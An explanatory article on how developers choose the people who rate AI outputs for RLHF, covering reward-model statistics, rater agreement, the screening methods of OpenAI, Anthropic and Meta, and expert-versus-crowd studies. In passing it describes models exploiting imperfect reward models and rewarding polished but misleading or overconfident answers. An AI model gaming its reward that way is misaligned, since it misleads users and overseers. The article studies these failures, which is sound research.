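# Choosing the people who rate AI outputs: expertise, sensitivity to harm, and what models learn from them

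## How does a rater's judgement end up in a model's behaviour?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents, good and bad alike. Developers call this stage pre-training. A model at this stage can continue a piece of writing, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question well, or at all. Developers therefore train it further, relying partly on people called raters (also annotators, labelers or teachers in some papers) to judge its outputs. Some raters are crowdworkers, whom developers recruit from general online labour platforms without asking for specialist knowledge. Others are domain experts, such as programmers or doctors, hired for their knowledge of the output's subject.

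The best-known way of using raters' judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. It produces an output, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. In RLHF the score comes from a second model, the reward model, which developers train to predict raters' judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, where contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then extended it to a wide range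 of requests with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, last revised in November 2026) describes it alongside two other methods, imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers still use reward models fitted to human choices. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a recent reasoning model from Nvidia, describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on pairs of answers that people had compared.

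### One coding question, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is a short function that sorts the list and returns the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length. Answer B is longer, with a comment on every line and a confident explanation underneath, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. Answer A is better. A rater sees both and picks one.

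This is a preference comparison. Developers could instead ask raters to write the ideal answer, but comparing answers is much easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Christiano and colleagues also found that, in some domains, people could compare two clips more easily than they could give one an absolute score.

A rater who tries the function on a small list will pick A, while one who only reads the two answers may well pick B. Either way, the developer usually stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. This format, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for a preference dataset, has no place for the rater's reason or identity. Raters often rank several answers at once to save time. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt,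 and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

The developer then builds a reward model by taking a language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. This number is the reward for a given prompt and answer. Training adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to receive higher rewards than rejected ones. One choice about medians hardly changes the model, but many thousands of choices teach it whatever the chosen answers have in common, which might be correct handling of awkward cases or might be comments and length. The reward model scores code only from its text, without running it.

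The reward model is then used to train the language model through reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater takes part in this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for it in InstructGPT carried no human labels. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, and their reward model then scored a million new summaries during reinforcement learning. If raters have tended to pick answers like B, the model will increasingly write long, heavily commented, confident code, even on questions that no rater has seen.

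Developers limit this drift by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those it had before reinforcement learning began. Liu and colleagues explain that a model that moves too far can exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model without giving better answers. The penalty applies whether the raters' judgements were sound or mistaken, so it weakens the effect of their mistakes but does not remove it.

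*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons. Training raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The training signal still comes entirely from the raters' choices, and the method relies on the same assumption about how people choose.

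### The choice model and its loss

That assumption deserves a closer look, because it is where a bare choice turns into a number. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the true quality of the two answers. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula gives a probability of 50% when the answers are equally good, approaching 100% as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess's Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

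The Greek letter β is the rationality parameter. It expresses how reliably a rater picks the truly better answer. At β = 0 the rater is guessing, and at a very high β the rater almost never misses even a small difference. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, use β in this sense to describe differences in expertise. (Ouyang and colleagues, among others, also write β for the weight of the penalty on drift. The two quantities are unrelated.)

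To fit a reward model, the developer looks for rewards under which the raters' actual choices would have been likely. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all N comparisons:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign turns a poor prediction into a large positive loss. Without it, minimising the loss would push the reward model towards the wrong predictions. In the median question, with β set to 1, if the reward model starts by scoring A half a point below B, it gives the rater's choice of A a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Once training has moved A to a full point above B, the probability is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

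The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward changes none of the predictions, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* advises developers to test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on the behaviour it produces, and to attach no absolute meaning to its raw scores.

### Many raters treated as one

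The same formula is ambiguous in a second way, because β, the rater's reliability, appears only as a multiplier of the reward gap. A rater with β = 2 facing a gap of 1 behaves exactly like a rater with β = 1 facing a gap of 2. Ordinary training resolves this by setting β to 1 for every comparison, which in effect assumes that one person, with one level of reliability, made all the choices. Daniels-Koch and Freedman note that RLHF methods assume a single teacher, even though gathering enough data usually takes many. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of rater effects among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

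Suppose answer A is truly better than answer B by a gap of 1. A careful rater with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a hurried one with β = 0.5 picks it 62%. If each supplies half of the data, A wins 75% of the comparisons, and a model fitted with β = 1 estimates the gap at about 1.11.

That is close to the truth, but only by luck. If the true gap is 4 instead, the careful rater picks A almost every time and the hurried one 88% of the time, which pools to 94% and gives a fitted gap of 2.76. This is about a third too small, because the hurried rater's occasional misses look like evidence that the answers are close. No single β reproduces both results, so two unlike raters can't be treated as one rater of intermediate skill.

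The distortion gets worse when different raters handle different subjects. Suppose the hurried raters judge all the code and the careful ones judge all the essays. A true gap of 1 then becomes 0.5 for code and 2 for essays. During reinforcement learning, a model would receive four times as much reward for improving an essay as for improving a program by the same amount, only because different raters judged the two subjects.

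As a partial remedy, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. Liu and colleagues review other partial remedies, which give each rater a separate β or let β vary with the subject. This becomes important once a system has to choose whom to ask.

None of these distortions reverses the order of the two answers. So long as β is above zero, the better answer wins more than half of its comparisons, and with enough data the reward model will rank it higher. Unreliable raters of this kind add expense and reduce precision, but their choices still carry information. This fits what Stiennon and colleagues found. Leaving out raters with poor agreement rates did not improve their reward model, and choices that raters had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the rest but still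 better to keep than to drop. However, they measured the reward model's accuracy against choices from their own raters, so a mistake common to the whole pool would have counted as a correct prediction.

### Random error and shared error

Everything so far concerns random error, in which raters miss the better answer independently of one another. Raters can also make shared errors, in which they miss it for the same reason and in the same direction. A developer who hires more people needs to know which kind of error the raters are making.

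If raters each pick the better answer 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote of nine raters is right 73% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites reasoning of this kind as a possible defence of majority labels on questions of fact.

If raters still decide independently but each picks the better answer only 40% of the time, because something about the worse answer attracts them, a majority vote of nine raters is right only 27% of the time, and a vote of 25 only 15%. Adding raters reduces the effect of random errors, but it makes the majority more likely to be wrong when most raters share the same error. In the median example, raters who do not test code and who like thorough comments will lean towards answer B, so a majority of nine hundred such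 raters would almost certainly choose it.

This matters even when only one person judges each pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison, but fitting a reward model to thousands of single judgements averages across them. Random slips largely cancel out, whereas a bias that raters share goes along with some visible feature of the text, which the reward model can learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* names length and confidence as two likely features. Raters may prefer a longer response because it seems more helpful, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

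The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human choices learned to write longer summaries. Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to those the Reddit users had written themselves, but correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, to around 65%. It is unclear whether the raters' preference for length was an error, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. Either way, that preference plausibly passed into the reward model and then into the finished model's writing.

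The same project provides rare data on how independent real raters are. Single raters agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority of three raters agreed on 77%. If the raters' disagreements with the researchers had been independent and equally likely on every pair, the majority would have agreed on about 81%. Some of the shortfall may be due to shared error, but a shortfall would also occur if some pairs were harder than others. For example, if raters matched the researchers 94% of the time on half of the pairs and chose at random on the other half, their average would still be 72%, but a majority of three would reach only about 74%. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so their view can't be treated as the truth either.

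### Why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

Developers seldom have the right answers to hand, so they check whether raters agree with one another. Four measures are common.

- Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement.
- Cohen's kappa corrects this for luck: it is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa does the same job for more than two raters.
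- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce, and it copes with any number of raters, missing judgements and numerical scales.
- The intraclass correlation applies to numerical scores, and gives the share of the variation that comes from differences between the items and not from the raters.

Correcting for chance makes a large difference when there are only two options. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if chance alone would give 50%. Agreement was far lower in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), where people who chose which of two texts better served a stated aim reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17. Under the same assumption about chance, that would mean they agreed less than 60% of the time.

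When a question has a right answer, low agreement is a useful warning, because raters who contradict each other cannot all be correct. High agreement is much weaker evidence that raters are right, since raters who all follow the same mistaken rule agree perfectly. Even independent raters can agree equally often whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two raters who are each right 60% of the time will agree on 52% of comparisons, and so will two who are each right 40% of the time, because they choose the same wrong answer more often. Similarly, independent raters would agree on 72.6% of comparisons if each were right about 84% of the time or about 16% of the time.

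Raters may also agree more for reasons other than skill. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who supplied no training data and did not take the screening test that the first group had passed. The second group agreed with each other more often, at 77.3%, but it is unlikely that screening had made the first group worse. The researchers on the summary project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them identify the better summary, or it may have led them to side with the most persuasive colleague, and the agreement rate does not show which. Coyne adds that agreement is a sensible check only when raters are supposed to converge on a standard, such as a fact or the developer's own policy. There is no reason to expect agreement when raters are there to represent a population's varied views.

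A reward model that predicts raters well has the same limitation. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the left-out raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters whose choices were used in training. So the models had learned something more general than the habits of particular individuals. But all five groups came from one hiring process, so the models would also have learned any error the groups shared. The paper describes InstructGPT as aligned to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly its raters and researchers.

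In an earlier OpenAI project, raters picked the best of four outputs, so guessing would match any given choice 25% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers agreed with their raters on only 46% of the summarisation tasks and 38% of the sentiment tasks. It calls using the same raters for training data and evaluation "perilous", because a good score then shows only that the model has fitted those raters. To find out whether the raters were right, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on them. For the median function, an automatic test could replace the rater by running both answers on 1, 2, 3, 4, which takes a few seconds.

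## How do developers select raters, and what are they selecting for?

A reward model learns what its raters have in common, including their shared errors, so developers shape it partly by deciding whom to hire. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published accounts of how they chose raters, and they looked for rather different things.

### The InstructGPT screening test

Raters on OpenAI's earlier language projects had mostly compared summaries, but InstructGPT's raters would see whatever customers typed in, some of it sensitive or controversial. So OpenAI wanted people who would notice harmful outputs and who understood the preferences of different demographic groups. It found candidates through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and screened them on four criteria, which Ouyang and colleagues describe.

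1. Candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and outputs, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings because it was, for example, toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had labelled the same set and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several outputs to the same customer prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
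3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team that collectively covered many areas.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Because the fourth criterion was subjective, they made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised data. The resulting team had about 40 contractors.

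A 75% cutoff is high for rankings, since the researchers on the summary project agreed with one another only 73% of the time, though on a different task. The first three criteria all measure how closely a candidate's judgement matches the researchers', so a candidate who flagged a slur that the researchers had missed would have lost marks.

Nineteen raters later answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, and 17 had an undergraduate or master's degree. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Fewer than half of the team replied, so the full group may have differed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

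### Did the model fit only the people OpenAI chose?

With so few raters, a model might learn to please only them. To check this, OpenAI showed outputs to its unscreened second group of raters. This group preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of its base model, GPT-3, about as often as the training raters did.

This is good evidence that InstructGPT's advantage was not limited to its own raters, but it reveals little about the screening, because the difference between the two models was large. The training raters preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 more often failed to attempt the task at all, which a rater can notice without any special sensitivity.

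The reward model's accuracy dropped slightly on raters left out of its training data. This drop is a finer measure, but every rater in that experiment came from the screened team. Neither test shows what the screening changed, because neither compared a model trained on screened raters' choices with one trained on unscreened raters' choices.

### Choosing people for their conversations

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a very different approach at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible responses at each turn and picked one. Anthropic opened the task to US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, then looked closely at the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data. It kept working with those whose dialogues were sophisticated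 and varied. After similarly vetting more people on Upwork, it had about 30 "select" workers.

Anthropic chose these raters by spot-checking their writing, not by measuring how often they agreed with its researchers or with one another. It guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also tend to judge responses well, and their writing was easier to check than their choices.

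Anthropic also tried more conventional checks. When crowdworkers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the responses were harder to choose between. Filtering by agreement could therefore have removed the people having the most demanding conversations. Anthropic also compared people's performance as reviewers with its own view of how well they wrote, and the two matched poorly. This counts somewhat against its guess that good writers make good judges, although the reviewing scores were unreliable.

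Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples and found that they agreed on only about 63%, a kappa of 0.26 if chance alone would give 50%. Yet the largest reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One would expect this if much of the disagreement was random error that cancelled out in training.

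The reward model also picked the better response in 86% of a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic wrote to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In all three of the mistakes it made with high confidence, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. It may have learned this from an error the crowdworkers shared, since they often preferred responses with broken web links. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's researchers wrote the test answers, while the reward model had trained only on model outputs.

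### Four tests at Meta

Like OpenAI, Meta tested raters for agreement, but in more stages. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes four tests.

Meta gave candidates four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on grammar to continue, and an average score of 4 on the other two parts. The second test had 42 questions, which covered sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for their writing. For the third, Meta's team first answered 31 questions about the quality of responses, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26. In the fourth, candidates wrote responses to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff scored them by hand.

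Short tests like these misclassify many candidates. If the 31 questions on the third test are equally hard and independent, a candidate who would agree with Meta's team 90% of the time in the long run still has about a 19% chance of failing, while one whose long-run agreement is 80% has about a 23% chance of passing. Requiring candidates to pass several tests lets fewer weak candidates through but also turns away more good ones.

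*Llama 2* also reports that the choice of platform or vendor could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". This is a direct statement from a large developer, but it comes without figures and concerns example answers that people wrote for the model to imitate, not preference comparisons.

### What developers disclose now

It is harder to find out how developers have selected raters more recently. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents behind OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The companies mostly explained how raters recorded their preferences, but said little about how they selected and trained the raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis also criticises recent reports for not disclosing how developers collected human feedback.

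*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025), which scores AI companies on what they make public, lists the labour behind training data among the areas where most or all developers had remained opaque over two rounds of scoring. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that several companies did clarify in 2024 that they used no human labour to create training data. The average score fell to 40 out of 100 in 2025, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing how closely the leading companies still follow the methods they described in 2022 and 2023.

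Some teams that build datasets and benchmarks still publish their requirements for raters, and many ask for credentials or exam results. Nvidia, for instance, set entry requirements for the specialists who rated its HelpSteer3 data. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare pairs of long research reports. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority's choice became training data. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, required its experts to pass an exam in their own field and then a trial of the work.

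*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, applied a similar method to moral questions. Raters had to have a master's degree, show no "obvious value biases" and score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book test. They also had to label 50 samples and reach a kappa of about 0.75 with experts' reference answers, which would mean agreeing about 87.5% of the time if there were two equally common labels. That requirement makes sense for questions about drug doses, but for dilemmas it may exclude people who understand the problem and reasonably disagree with the experts.

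### What is a rater's judgement for?

Whether that exclusion is a mistake depends on what the developer wants from its raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement by giving the answers the designers would give if they had time to look at every case. They may supply evidence about facts, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may hold authority, meaning that whom they represent gives the designers a reason to follow their decision even if the designers disagree with it.

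Coyne reads InstructGPT mainly as a case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", although they also name the preferences of raters and customers. Meta's third test is an even clearer case of extension, because candidates passed by matching the team's own answers. Coyne treats Anthropic's project as a case of evidence, because the company chose crowdworkers for qualities that suggested good judgement and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

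Coyne criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for mixing two uses of raters, gathering evidence and extending the researchers' views. Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its select workers on Slack, which made their judgement less independent of its own. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, a question better suited to gathering evidence.

The criticism of OpenAI seems too strong. Coyne allows that designers may want to track something beyond their own opinions, such as what different communities find offensive. If that was OpenAI's aim, its question about groups was sensible, but its flagging test was weak. The test scored people on agreement with researchers, which is a poor measure of how well they know what offends groups the researchers know little about.

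### One offensive answer, three ways to judge it

Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a slur, and the model prints them in full. A hundred raters see the answer, and 30 call it offensive.

If the raters are there to extend the developer's judgement, their task is to decide whether the answer breaks company policy. The developer should recruit people who can learn the policy and drop those who keep departing from it. It can compare their ratings with its own labels for the same answers. Agreement among raters is also a useful check, since they are all supposed to apply the same standard. The developer can treat disagreement as noise and take the majority's verdict, which here is that the answer is not offensive. If it thinks the majority has misread the policy, it can overrule them.

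When raters supply evidence about what a community finds offensive, the developer needs a sample that resembles the community, or people who are unusually good at judging its views. Disagreeing with the researchers is no reason to drop a rater, and a divided community will produce divided raters, so neither of the previous checks is suitable. The developer could instead compare its results with a larger survey of the same population. If an answer offends 30% of people, the developer should also record that figure, because a majority vote would give the answer the same label as one that offended only 2%.

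The developer might also want to know whether printing the word would harm the people it refers to, which is closer to a question of fact. Coyne argues that people in the affected group may foresee harms that outsiders miss, so the pool should be diverse even if it does not mirror the population. A simple majority vote is risky because if only a small group can recognise the harm, everyone else will outvote them.

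Finally, the raters might hold authority over what the model is allowed to say. The developer would then recruit them at random or as a representative sample, and agree in advance to accept their decision. Screening them for agreement with its researchers would undermine that authority. Anyone evaluating the process should check whether the selection was fair. Majority rule is the usual starting point for reaching a decision, but its fairness needs a separate argument, and it is easier to defend when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others.

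Coyne argues that a representative group of raters could have this kind of authority if the developer consents, but that a single rater does not. The pools described above would not qualify as representative. OpenAI's raters were mostly young graduates, judging by those who answered its survey, and none of the 28 select workers who answered Anthropic's was over 54.

The wording of the question should also match the role developers want raters to play. Raters apply the designers' judgement when they answer "Does this fit company policy?", give evidence about a community when they answer "Would most people find this offensive?", and decide for themselves when they answer "Should the system be able to produce this?" If the question is only "Is this offensive?", each rater has to guess which role is intended, and a developer who combines the votes may be adding up answers to different questions.

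For offensiveness, Coyne recommends treating raters' answers as evidence about community standards. Developers who follow this advice still have to decide whose answers to count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions they have no real opinion about. They found that in two datasets, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

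Consistency is a better test here than agreement with others, because a person can consistently hold a minority view. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, so removing inconsistent raters also shifts the overall ratings. The changed verdicts do not show which set of labels was closer to the community's views, or how models trained on each set would differ.

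### Splitting the task into dimensions

Coyne concludes that developers should divide the rating task into separate dimensions and choose raters, instructions, checks and voting rules for each, instead of looking for one process that suits every judgement. For example, domain experts could judge whether a drug dose is correct, people trained in the company's preferences could judge tone, and a representative sample could judge offensiveness. Helpfulness could itself be divided into qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

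Anthropic's experience supports at least the first step. It collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because the more helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery, for example, is also the more harmful one. Raters asked for a single overall choice would have to resolve that conflict themselves, and the data would not show how they did it.

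However, a single reward model can sometimes handle separate questions. When Anthropic trained reward models on both sets together, the models learned to handle both, and larger ones did better.

Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each. On new comparisons about helpfulness, the helpfulness model predicted raters' choices 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was much smaller on comparisons about safety, where the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Each model had also trained on some data of the other kind. These figures compare only the two specialised models, so they cannot show whether either would beat a single model trained on all the data.

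Coyne's proposal goes further than either project because, as far as their papers show, neither company recruited people for their fitness to judge a specific dimension or combined votes differently for each one. The evidence so far supports asking separate questions when qualities conflict, but no one has tested whether matching raters to each question produces a better model. Matching them would mean recruiting several pools of raters and spending more on computation.

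A developer that splits the task must also combine the results. In the example of the two median functions, suppose one group of raters scores the correct answer, A, 2 points higher for correctness, and another scores the heavily commented answer, B, 3 points higher for clarity. B wins by a point if the scores are weighted equally, but A wins by a point if correctness counts double. The two groups' points also may not be comparable, because more reliable raters produce larger gaps in reward for the same difference in quality.

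Coyne acknowledges this problem without solving it, but notes that a single overall judgement also contains a hidden weighting. The same three roles apply to choosing the weights, which could come from the designers, from evidence or from representatives of the public. In practice, the companies have chosen them. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data. Meta told the people writing example answers to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. It also left out of its safety data every comparison in which a rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

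## Do experts and crowdworkers give different labels, and does it change the reward model?

Domain experts can improve a reward model only if they judge outputs differently from crowdworkers and that difference remains after training, which in effect averages thousands of single judgements. Researchers have measured whether the two groups' judgements differ far more often than whether the difference affects the trained model.

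### Two pools, the same comparisons

The most direct evidence comes from MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues introduced in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). It contains 10,461 preference comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

Papers differ on who these experts were. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) calls them screened domain experts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says the project recruited its raters through the platform Prolific and determined expertise by whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) mentions only workers "of different expertise". If a degree was the main requirement, a historian may have counted as an expert on a chemistry question. The experts would then have had more education than the crowdworkers,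 but not necessarily more knowledge of the subject.

Each pool had only two raters, so any disagreement left it without a majority, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha therefore based the main results on the 2,885 comparisons (27.6% of the total) where the two raters in each pool agreed with each other. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these. Usually one pool preferred a response and the other called a tie, but on 9.2% of the 2,885, or about 265 comparisons, they preferred opposite responses.

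Jha calls 9.2% a floor because the comparisons on which each pair of raters agrees are probably the easier ones. With enough raters to settle the other 7,576, the pools would probably reverse each other more often there. This is a reasonable guess but not a strict bound. Counting every split pool as a tie leaves the same 265 or so reversals out of all 10,461 comparisons, or 2.5%. Other rules for breaking splits raise the figure to as much as 29.8%, but an arbitrary rule also creates some reversals itself.

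Some reversals would occur even if the two pools were identical. Suppose all four raters come from one pool, are split at random into two pairs, never call a tie, and each independently pick the better answer 82% of the time. Among the comparisons where the raters within each pair agree, the two pairs will pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Jha does not report how often randomly formed pairs reversed each other, so it is unclear how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise.

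A second dataset in the same study adds to the doubt. On 246 items from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, Jha compared the benchmark's own authors with experts they had recruited. These groups reversed each other on 8.5% of items, almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did, even though neither group included ordinary crowdworkers. The best evidence that MultiPref's pools do differ is indirect. Three AI raters agreed with the crowdworkers roughly 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts, which would be surprising if the pools were interchangeable.

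What the raters disagreed about also matters. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed comparisons and found that length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14%. Knowing chemistry does not help a rater decide whether a 50-word answer is better than a 350-word one. But the researchers may have missed some errors too, and a domain expert would be most useful in those cases.

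### Why the ranking of models did not change

Jha also ranked the six models by how often their answers won, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers', and the two rankings were identical. Because a win rate is an average, the wins a model gains when the pool changes can offset the ones it loses. Changing the pool moved the six win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, while all but one of the gaps between neighbouring models were at least 2.5 points. The other gap was only 0.8 points, and Jha estimated a 38% chance that those two models would swap places, though they did not.

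Ranking more models over the same range would make a change in order more likely. Ten evenly spaced models would be about 2.2 points apart, and shifts of the size Jha measured would give each neighbouring pair a just under 20% chance of swapping places. The chance that all nine pairs keep their order is then about 14%, which gives Jha's estimate of an 86% chance that at least one pair swaps. For 20 models, the estimate exceeds 99.9%.

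These figures are approximate because they assume even spacing and independent shifts. Jha supports them by noting that the same method gives 28% for six evenly spaced models, and that the real ranking also changed in 28% of resampled datasets. But the six real models were not evenly spaced, and the method gives about 60% when applied to their actual gaps, so the match may be a coincidence. The general point is more likely to hold, because models on large public leaderboards tend to be close together.

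Jha did not train a reward model. The paper conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement between pools, because they learn from individual comparisons instead of win rates. But random reversals should mostly cancel out in training. A reward model would learn something different from each pool only if the reversals cluster around some feature, such as fluent answers that contain mistakes. The reversal rate alone cannot show whether they do.

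### Creative writing, where the majority flips

In creative writing, the difference between expert and general readers' labels does follow a recognisable feature. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 readers from master's programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Readers saw two short passages imitating the same well-known author, one by a trained human writer and one by a model, and chose the one they thought was better written.

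When the researchers only prompted the models, the trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. (The paper reports these as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which are the odds that the AI passage wins divided by the odds that the human passage wins.) A developer who trained on majority verdicts would therefore reward opposite kinds of writing depending on which group they hired. The trained readers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

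The trained readers chose a passage less often the more confidently an AI detector identified it as machine-written, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. The general readers did not penalise such passages. Since a reward model can pick up clichés from the text alone, this difference could plausibly carry over into models trained on each group's labels.

However, the gap depended on what people were judging. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages, by 58% to 42% among trained readers and 70% to 30% among general readers. People from the same group as the trained readers had written the human passages. Nobody judged their own work, but the trained readers may have favoured a style they had been trained in. The models were from 2024, so the original gap may be different with current ones.

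Earlier studies fit the same pattern. According to a table in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), AI writing did better than human writing in two studies with average readers and worse in two with literary experts. Those studies also differed in their models and human writers, so they do not isolate the effect of the reader.

### HelpSteer3: engineers judging code

For code, the fullest public account is Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset of 40,476 preference comparisons in four parts. Raters needed work experience in software engineering for the code part, a degree in a relevant subject for the science part and fluency in the language for the multilingual part. The general part had no such requirement. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed.

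Three to five raters independently judged each pair of responses. They chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models. In addition to the standard guidelines, Nvidia told the engineers to judge whether the code had enough comments and followed established coding styles.

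### What an agreement of 0.89 measures

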